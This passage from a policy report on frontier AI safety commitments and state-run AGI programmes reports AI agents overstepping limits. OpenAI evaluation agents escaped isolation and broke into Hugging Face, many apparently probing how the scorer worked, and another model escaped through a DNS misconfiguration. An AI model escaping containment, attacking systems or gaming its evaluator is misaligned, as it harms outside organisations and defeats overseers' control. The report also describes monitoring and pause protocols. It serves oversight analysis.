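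The threshold led OpenAI to stop work, spend money and restrict the product. OpenAI limited access to the strongest cyber tools while acknowledging that this would also hinder some legitimate defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But the release came only 27 days after the first warning.

The safeguards also came late, when part of Astra's development was already over. OpenAI requires them for a Critical model during development as well as before release, but it could not recognise Astra as Critical until it had trained a version good enough to test. It also disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not previously covered every training run in which a model could use tools.

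Under the new, more demanding monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed to run a model by about 20%. A programme that claims similar monitoring should be able to show assessors a similar increase.

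The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure but objects that OpenAI set the scale and the Critical threshold and made the assessment itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether another company's highest level means the same thing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had earlier called the Critical threshold extremely high and the one below it, High, vague. That criticism was supported in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into another company's systems. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not among them, so models below the top threshold could already do serious damage.

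### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the best-known promise in the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic replaced it on 24 February. The company now commits to delay a model that passes the automated-research threshold in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, and this commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safety measures are as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often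 lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Outsiders will have even less information, so they could seldom prove that it had broken the promise.

Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet. The argument reasonably describes one company's limited influence. But a pledge to pause is most valuable in a close race, and in that case Anthropic now promises to pause only if its rivals are safe too.

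Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The timing suggests that the old rules were about to become burdensome, but it does not show that Anthropic changed them for that reason, since the problem of rivals was also real.

Anthropic disclosed the change itself, as it took effect. It keeps old versions of the policy online and logs the differences between them. Even so, some people had been misled about how firm the old promise was. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Informal assurances from staff are poor evidence of what a company will do when its circumstances change.

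Anthropic replaced the pledge with public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company calls these goals ambitious but not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one that it met early. The company aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for defeating its own weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. It reported success in October 2026. This is better evidence than a promise, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

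Although it had dropped the pledge nine months earlier, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, Scripps News reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company was moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any incident had prompted the delay.

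The pause counts in Anthropic's favour and shows that a company may do more than its policy demands. An assessor can credit it as conduct, but it should not raise the grade for the written commitment, because the pause was voluntary and the company can end it at will.

### Agents that reached real systems

The worst publicly known incident of 2026 happened during a test, before release. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to see their full abilities in cyber evaluations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to attack it.

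The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published in late August, and from Fortune's coverage. A separate investigation by METR, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

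OpenAI later argued, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That may be true, but it is little reassurance, because the company had deliberately weakened the safeguards for the test. Developers write frameworks mainly with release in mind, but here the danger came from measuring an ability that OpenAI's framework required it to measure. A programme that tests for dangerous abilities needs containment that will hold if the model turns out to have them.

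Anthropic's disclosure took longer. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The public therefore learned of the earliest cases from the developer, about three months late. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the revelations about Hugging Face had prompted a series of similar admissions across the industry, including the hacking of an Australian government website. Outsiders might well have waited longer if Hugging Face had not gone public.

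OpenAI responded with pauses of its own. On 18 August it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point and restarted on 28 August.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. Training and evaluation of the most capable models stopped for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* dates the restart to 1 October. The news became public within about five days, but the first reports disagreed about the cause. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the September escape,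 while the Associated Press attributed it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government sites.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November account of its safety process, OpenAI named the model as one it held back when it needed more time to meet its standards. Outsiders don't know which test the model failed or what result would have allowed its release.

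The evidence for these pauses comes mainly from OpenAI, so they score 2 at best on this reference's scale. The pauses also went beyond anything in its April 2025 framework. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed a broader approach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* then argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats a full safety case as an aspiration. An assessor who read only the published framework would have missed most of what OpenAI was doing by the end of the year, both good and bad.

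California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and he blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The 80 may include minor events, but if the court confirms a large share of them, the incidents that became public in the summer were a small sample.

### How outsiders score companies

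The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The July 2026 edition graded nine companies from A+ to F in six areas. It used 37 indicators, including ten for information sharing but only four each for safety frameworks, governance and "existential safety", which concerns extreme risks from future systems.

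| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
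| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies all got their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety. They are much better at telling people about their work than at showing they could control a far more capable system. The overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell from the previous edition, and only Meta's rose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

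An obvious objection to such an index is that it rewards documents over conduct. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. For example, the Future of Life Institute placed OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. In the summer of 2026, within days of the index's publication, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of those tests and broke into Hugging Face.

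The grade can still be right, because a company that never tests its models for hacking avoids accidents during such tests but may release a more dangerous model without knowing it. However, the grade measured how much OpenAI tested, and readers could easily have mistaken it for a measure of how safely OpenAI tested. An index that also counted incidents and how long each company took to disclose them would be harder to score well on through paperwork alone.

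METR's comparison avoids this problem by giving no grades. It sets out the elements that the companies' frameworks have in common, such as capability thresholds, so it is a better source for an assessor checking whether a promise exists and how companies usually word it. It does not assess whether companies keep their promises, and the texts it covers predate the 2026 revisions.

Neither exercise covers a state-run developer. The nearest case in the index is Z.ai, the state-backed company formerly called Zhipu AI. A secretive national laboratory would probably get an F. Like a "No" in the World Internet Conference's review, that grade could reflect either secrecy or neglect.

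### Why outsiders can assess companies at all

Publishing a safety policy lets critics hold the company to it. Critics could show that Anthropic had removed the pledge only because the old text of its policy was public. But a company can revise its policy at any time, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so an assessor has to record which version was in force on the day of a decision.

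Competition can encourage firms to adopt each other's safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. He claims that other companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterwards. He has an interest in believing this, since it justifies building the technology, but the mechanism is plausible where a few firms compete for the same scarce researchers. Competition can also discourage caution. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, from People Matters, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and now wants shared thresholds so that careful developers do not fall behind.

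Employees know things that no published report contains, and they can resign and talk. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Staff may still have to keep technical details confidential, which makes their warnings hard for outsiders to check. Those who own shares could also lose money if a warning lowers the share price, and Anthropic's shares have been publicly traded since 19 November.

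Customers complain when a product fails, but they see only the released version. Both the Hugging Face attack and the September escape happened in research systems that no customer used. Investors care about the whole company, including the parts that customers never see. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news that the model would be delayed, which suggests that investors do not always punish caution. This evidence is thin because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and its value had already swung between about $2 trillion and $1.3 trillion.

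Public pressure has helped outside evaluators gain some access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, in part to meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, Transluce will search for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data and unreleased models. Their reports could raise the rating of some of OpenAI's measures to a 3, if the company cannot block unwelcome findings.

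Unlike any of these groups, a court can order a company to hand over internal records and require witnesses to answer under oath. California's case could establish how many of the 80 alleged incidents took place and who knew about them. But a lawsuit usually begins after the harm and can take years, by which time the company will have replaced the models involved. If the parties settle, the records may never become public.

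## How a state's incentives and powers change the safety problem

Customers, investors and rival firms can punish a company for carelessness, but they have much less influence over a government. A government also has powers that companies lack, such as ordering a whole industry to stop. How much this changes the safety problem depends on the programme. A developer still faces most commercial pressures after a ministry buys shares in it, whereas a classified national laboratory faces almost none.

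### Why a state programme could be safer

Advocates of state control usually begin with companies' need for revenue. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared unrestrained corporate development and claimed that they could be trusted to do better. Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives then captured these companies too. If so, a public laboratory might do better because it does not need revenue. It could keep a finished model off the market for a year without missing a sales target.

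But public bodies also have deadlines and tight budgets. NASA did not run its Space Shuttle for profit, yet the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 partly blamed politicians. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes a passage saying that past decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA's headquarters "set the Columbia accident in motion" by straining resources and schedules. A minister who has promised a national model before an election may push for speed as much as an investor would.

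A state could also end competition at home. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines the effects of merging the separate AGI efforts of the United States and its allies. Developers who fear being beaten have a reason to skimp on safety, and a merged project would have no Western competitor to fear. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but suspect the gain would be small, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation might restrain separate companies without a merger. A merger would also end some useful competition, in which companies look for flaws in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

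Another argument for a single project is that it could protect model weights better. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government could guard it as it guards its own secrets. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign states might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the projects it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson think the weights would be harder to steal but thieves would try harder, and they cannot say which effect would be larger. They expect more benefit against weaker thieves than against China, which has ample resources and would have the strongest motive.

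A government could secure several companies' weights without merging the companies, and its own security record is not always reassuring. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that US regulators can fine companies heavily for data breaches, while the federal government loses huge amounts of sensitive data to foreign actors with little effect on the careers of those responsible.

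A state's most distinctive advantage is its authority to stop every AI developer within its borders. A company that pauses alone may fall behind, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, regards control of AI as a question of sovereignty and wants the US government to use the Defense Production Act to take over AI companies without compensation. He objects to Anthropic's promotion of a draft bill that would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. His reading is hostile, since such thresholds often mark the cases that need special rules and leave smaller harms to ordinary law. But he is right that a company has an interest in where the threshold is set.

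A government with the authority to stop AGI development may not want to do so. Hadshar and Davidson warn that if a country centralises its AI work to beat China, its leaders may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even if the country has a comfortable lead. By contrast, companies voluntarily paused several times in 2026.

Advocates also appeal to democratic legitimacy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which AGI quickly leads to far more capable systems, and the first project to build it gains enough power to dominate the world. The note argues that corporate governance was not designed to control political power on that scale. A private system would by default answer to the chief executive or the company's board, and the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Democratic government has a better record of controlling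 political power than any other system people have tried. The note adds that a government would probably take over a successful private project anyway, but in haste and without involving other countries.

The note claims only that this scenario makes a government-led project more desirable, not that such a project would be better overall. It also makes a strong argument against government-led projects. A company is less likely than a government to dominate the world, because its own government has far greater force, can monitor it and can seize control of it. No authority has the same power over a sovereign state. The note therefore favours a coalition of democracies over a single government.

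### Why a state programme could be less safe

A state programme with no rivals at home can still have rivals abroad, and it may misjudge them. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that Albert Einstein signed a letter in August 1939 warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. He later called it his biggest regret. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme to build the bomb in June 1942 because his advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The United States kept racing Germany anyway. An American crash programme to beat a Chinese national AGI project could repeat the error, since nobody has found such a project in China's public documents.

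Going faster might make a race safer. Hadshar and Davidson explain that pooling all Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time for caution. A country that is eighteen months ahead, for example, can pause for a year without falling behind. But China might centralise in response, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Hadshar and Davidson leave open whether centralisation would make the race with China better or worse.

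A state can keep secrets more easily than a company because it can enforce secrecy with criminal law. Someone who describes a classified project's failures after leaving it may go to prison, whereas a former company employee who criticises the company's safety may lose money. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, wartime secrecy suppressed dissent among the atomic scientists. Some secrecy protects the public, because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would be dangerous. But governments can also classify a document because it is embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell from the classification whether that was the reason.

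Legal liability is weaker as well. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, observes that legal protections written for military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk. A developer working for the armed forces may therefore face less legal risk than one selling to the public. Governments are often immune from lawsuits unless they have consented to them, and when they lose, taxpayers pay. A state can afford to compensate the victims of a large disaster, which would bankrupt most companies, but this gives the officials in charge little reason to be careful beforehand.

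Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. If one project replaces several, fewer people outside it have the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. With no competitors, the project can hold back its best systems for its own use. It would also work closely with the president, who has more time for one project than for five. In the worst case, a small group could use its exclusive access to these systems to carry out a coup and establish a permanent dictatorship. The group might give the models "secret loyalties", meaning that they covertly serve particular people, and fewer independent experts would be able to notice.

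A dispute in 2026 showed why independence matters. Gibbons describes how Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense after refusing to give way over lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts called unlawful. Anthropic could refuse and go to court because it was a separate company with other customers, whereas the government could replace the director of a state laboratory who refused the same request.

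Governments could design a centralised project to limit the concentration of power. They might publish its risk analyses, forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media, or let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson regard such rules as less robust than competition. A government can repeal a rule, while companies must keep selling their products to stay in business. Hadshar and Davidson have also not seen a plan that gives a good account of what would make a project obey its checks and balances once it had become enormously powerful. Power might still become highly concentrated in private hands without centralisation, in which case centralising would add less to the danger.

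Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good. They expect it to concentrate power to an extreme degree, with benefits too small to outweigh that harm, because China would probably speed up and try harder to steal the weights, and because governments could regulate and protect several projects instead. They list many ways they could be wrong, such as if regulation of separate companies failed or only a single project could be made secure enough. They also put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

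Their question is about the number of projects, not who owns them, so the argument applies only partly to most state programmes. State funding for a South Korean developer would not remove its foreign competitors, and might not remove its domestic ones. They also believe that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them, which is a reason to examine each programme's actual checks. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* rejects state control more generally, arguing that every technological revolution produces calls for it in the name of safety or jobs. This history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show whether a particular safeguard would work.

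### Governments as regulators of other governments

A state that runs an AGI programme also writes the rules for it and employs the inspectors. The best statistical evidence on how well this works comes from *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016), which compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. Konisky and Teodoro chose these facilities because public and private ones do similar work under the same environmental laws.

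They begin with a simple theory. An operator obeys a rule when obeying costs less than breaking it, which one can write as

C + S < p × F + R

Here C is the direct cost of complying, S is the cost of securing the money for it, p is the chance that the regulator imposes a penalty that survives an appeal, F is the size of the penalty, and R is the loss of customers and investors. Konisky and Teodoro assume that C and F are the same for public and private owners. S is higher for a public agency, because it has to win political support for new spending, while a firm can often pass the cost on to its customers. p and R are lower for an agency, because it has more political allies and fewer competitors.

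Suppose a new filter costs $10 million and the fine for not having one is $30 million. A firm would spend another $1 million raising the money. Without the filter, it would have a 40% chance of being fined and would lose $2 million of business. Complying would cost it $11 million and violating the rule an expected $14 million, so it installs the filter. For a public agency, getting the money through the council costs the equivalent of another $4 million. Without the filter, it would have a 30% chance of being fined and would lose business worth $0.5 million. Complying would cost the agency $14 million and violating the rule an expected $9.5 million, so it leaves the filter out, even if its managers are as public-spirited as the firm's.

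Regulators also have reasons not to penalise government agencies. A fine on an agency falls on the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and the agency may get it overturned. Nor can a regulator easily threaten to shut down an agency that provides essential services. Konisky and Teodoro give the example of the Environmental Protection Agency and the US Navy.

To test the theory, they used the agency's records of virtually every regulated power plant, hospital and water utility, though they counted only utilities that served at least 10,000 people. The government owned 11% of the 3,102 power plants in the sample, 18% of the 1,009 hospitals and 89% of the 4,277 water utilities. The statistical models allowed for differences between states and years, each facility's earlier violations, local poverty and unemployment, and technical factors such as plant size or water source.

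| Outcome | Facilities | Public compared with private | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules | Power plants and hospitals, 2000–2011 | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | Power plants and hospitals, 2000–2011 | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | Water utilities, 2010–2013 | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | Water utilities, 2010–2013 | 29% more | Yes |
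| Any punitive measure after a clean-air violation | Power plants and hospitals | About 1% less likely | No |
| Financial penalty after a clean-air violation | Power plants and hospitals | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking-water violation | Water utilities | About 3% less likely | No |

The differences in compliance are consistent but modest. The 20% increase in high-priority violations, for example, is about one percentage point, since only about 5% of the facilities were in that category in a given year. The evidence on punishment is weaker, because only one of the three differences is statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean-air comparison to all large facilities, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was not statistically significant, which they attribute to the great variety of facilities in the larger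 group.

The largest gap is in monitoring violations, which matter most for assessing AI. A utility commits one when it fails to take samples, analyse them properly or report problems in time. Management is almost entirely responsible for missing samples, whereas contamination may be partly due to the condition of the river. If the same pattern holds for AI, a state programme's test records may be less complete than a company's, and an assessor should ask to see the raw records as well as the summary.

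The study cannot prove that public ownership causes violations, since governments may own the facilities that are hardest to run. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky himself warns against simplistic conclusions. The law was federal, but most of the public facilities belonged to local governments. Of the 346 public power plants, 302 were local and 15 were federal. A national AGI programme, by contrast, would answer to the same government as its regulator, which would probably make enforcement even harder.

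The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, is an example of that harder case. Konisky and Teodoro describe how it resisted environmental laws that obstructed its Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative and court decisions, and then Congress exempted the dam from the law. A company can also ask for an exemption, but a government's own project has more support in the legislature. An assessor should therefore find out how easily the programme's political superiors could change the law that binds it.

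### The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator

American nuclear history shows what can happen when one body must both promote a technology and keep it safe. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and weapons plants in January 1947. From 1954 it also had to encourage a private nuclear power industry and regulate that industry's safety. In the mid-1960s, a team updating the commission's 1957 study of reactor accidents found that an accident at a large modern reactor could do much more damage than that study had estimated. The commission did not publish the findings until 1973.

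Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and the weapons plants to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The new regulator had no authority over most of the weapons plants, so the agency, and later the department, that produced plutonium for bombs also judged whether its own production was safe until 1988.

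By the late 1980s, the public knew about ageing reactors and widespread contamination at the nuclear weapons sites. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that can inspect the plants, demand documents and make recommendations. The secretary of energy must answer each recommendation publicly but may reject it, and the board cannot impose fines. In June 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged nobody from the Department of Energy.

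Congress thus separated promotion from regulation for the civilian industry first, and much later and less completely for the secret plants that the government ran. AI law could develop in the same way if legislators regulate commercial models and exempt defence. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* suggests that nuclear technology was easier to regulate than AI because states developed it, although accidents still happened. But the weapons plants went without an outside inspector for so long because the state owned them.

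### NASA's safety offices

The programmes that NASA's safety staff oversaw also paid for them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces this problem through several decades. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but their funding remained linked to the programmes they were supposed to oversee. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at its headquarters but did not give its head that authority. In 1990 government auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were judging.

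In 1999 an assessment team found that NASA's shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risks. A task force in 2002 observed that NASA had no truly independent safety body that could halt a critical part of a mission. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to tolerate it without a proper engineering reason. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board that investigated the accident, as saying that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

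NASA's managers first told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that the agency had a culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. The board found that this "did not reflect reality". On this reference's scale, the managers' description would have earned a 1. An outside opinion might not have corrected it. In 1996 NASA's advisory panel, which was formally independent but relied mainly on NASA employees as support staff, concluded that a new contract transferring much of the safety work to a private company had created no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several near-accidents, the assessment team disagreed.

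The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted safety staff with their own budget and, as Spaceflight Now reports, a technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It knew this was possible because it had studied three organisations that managed dangerous technology well. Two of them, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion and submarine safety programmes, belonged to the same government as NASA, so a state can supervise its own dangerous work effectively. An assessor can check for this independence in a programme's accounts by finding out who pays the safety team and what happens to its budget when it delays a launch.

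### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Doctors had no warning of what they were treating. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, so admitting the cause would have meant admitting that it was violating the treaty. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

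The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could investigate the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The US government blamed an accident at a weapons facility, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had been responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then worked out where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

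The official admission took thirteen years. As far as anyone knows, the slowest of the AI companies' disclosures in 2026 took about three months. The Soviet government controlled the press and the courts, so a democracy probably would not have kept the secret as long. But any government has a motive to conceal an accident in a programme whose existence it denies. A government whose AGI programme had secretly broken an international agreement would have the same motive to describe a model's escape as an ordinary cyberattack.

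### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Gibbons thinks nuclear comparisons have misled AI policy, although she finds parts of them useful. One useful parallel is the danger of leaving an enormous decision to one person. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a dangerous model. But she argues that the two cases differ because voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and the armed forces can refuse an illegal order. Company executives have no democratic mandate and face fewer such limits.

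A state AGI programme would bring the decision back under those limits in countries that have them. But one of the limits, the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse an order, works only while a leader needs them to carry it out, and a sufficiently capable AI system might do their work instead. A president still needs a crew to launch a missile, so the comparison with nuclear weapons makes a state AGI programme look safer than it would be.

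Gibbons also contrasts the US military, which aims to keep its nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", with AI companies, which make money by distributing their models quickly and widely. A state programme could keep its models locked away, which would make it more like a nuclear programme than a company is. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* regards government control as the crucial difference between the atomic bomb project and AI, and a state AGI programme would remove that difference. But locking a model away would not be enough to control it. OpenAI was not distributing the models that attacked Hugging Face. They found their own way out of a test environment, which a warhead cannot do, and Gibbons uses the incident to argue that nuclear weapons are much easier to keep under control.

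A race to build AGI also has no clear finishing line. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, simple weapon changes its position in the world. The strategic value of AI increases by degrees. A government that came second in AI would therefore lose less than one without nuclear weapons, so it has less reason to take desperate risks. But a government that believes it is racing may never reach a point where it can decide it has won and slow down.

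Comparisons between organisations are more reliable than comparisons between technologies. A safety officer whose funding depends on the programme director has the same difficulty whether the programme is building a shuttle or a language model. The same applies to a regulator that must promote what it regulates, and to a government that must reveal a secret programme to report an accident. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), written by two nuclear specialists, argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework. For a state programme, that means first addressing the same domestic arrangements that failed at NASA and the weapons plants.

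The lessons about detection are harder to apply to AGI. Meselson's team could reconstruct the release at Sverdlovsk because it had killed people along the path of the wind. But a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, and a leader who uses a model to spy on opponents may leave no trace outside the programme. Most of the histories also describe failures, so they are better evidence of how state oversight goes wrong than of how often it does. Konisky and Teodoro do measure how often it goes wrong, but for routine pollution and water testing, where inspectors had the right to enter and knew what to look for.

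## What a government-run project would need in place of a company framework

A ministry could copy a company's safety framework word for word and still have little protection, because much of the pressure on a company to keep its promises comes from customers, competitors and courts. Hastings-Woodhouse has drawn up a detailed list of what a state would need instead, based on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper gives neither their names nor their number, so a reader can't tell how many support any particular feature. Her scenario is a single American project under direct government control, and she takes no position on whether that is likely or wise.

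Her seven safety features are rules for reporting danger, rules for pausing, a board with legal power, audit and risk monitoring, a division that tracks rival states, a project on verifying international agreements, and a plan for letting AI systems do research. All seven depend on leaders who are willing to abandon the race. She wants the project to keep measuring how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to get AI systems that are more capable than people to behave as intended, and to keep open the option of quitting if the evidence is bad. A government that founded the project to win a race may find that option harder to accept than any of the seven features.

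### Three triggers for a report

The technical staff who work with a model will usually learn of a danger first. Hastings-Woodhouse would require them to report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever "effective compute" grows by a set factor or a model shows an ability on a list prepared in advance. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a project uses four times the computing power with algorithms four times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixteenfold. When she compared company frameworks in early 2025, OpenAI set the trigger at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

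A project that reports quarterly and at every doubling of effective compute would write eight reports in a year of sixteenfold growth, four for the quarters and four for the doublings. Reporting at every fourfold increase instead of every doubling would reduce the total to six, and reporting at every sixfold increase would reduce it to five. If growth is steady, the doublings coincide with the ends of the quarters, so a project that may combine its reports would write only four. The growth trigger is more useful when progress comes in bursts. A project that went through all four doublings between early February and the middle of March would have to report four times before the first quarterly report was due.

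Now suppose that growth is steady and on 10 May the model suddenly becomes able to break into well-defended networks. The next quarterly report and the next doubling both fall on 30 June, 51 days later. The list of abilities would catch the change first, possibly on the same day, but only if hacking is on the list and staff test for it between reports. Otherwise, the leadership will hear of it on 30 June at the earliest. The growth trigger may miss this kind of change, because a new training technique or tool can give a model an ability before anyone has worked out how much it adds to effective compute.

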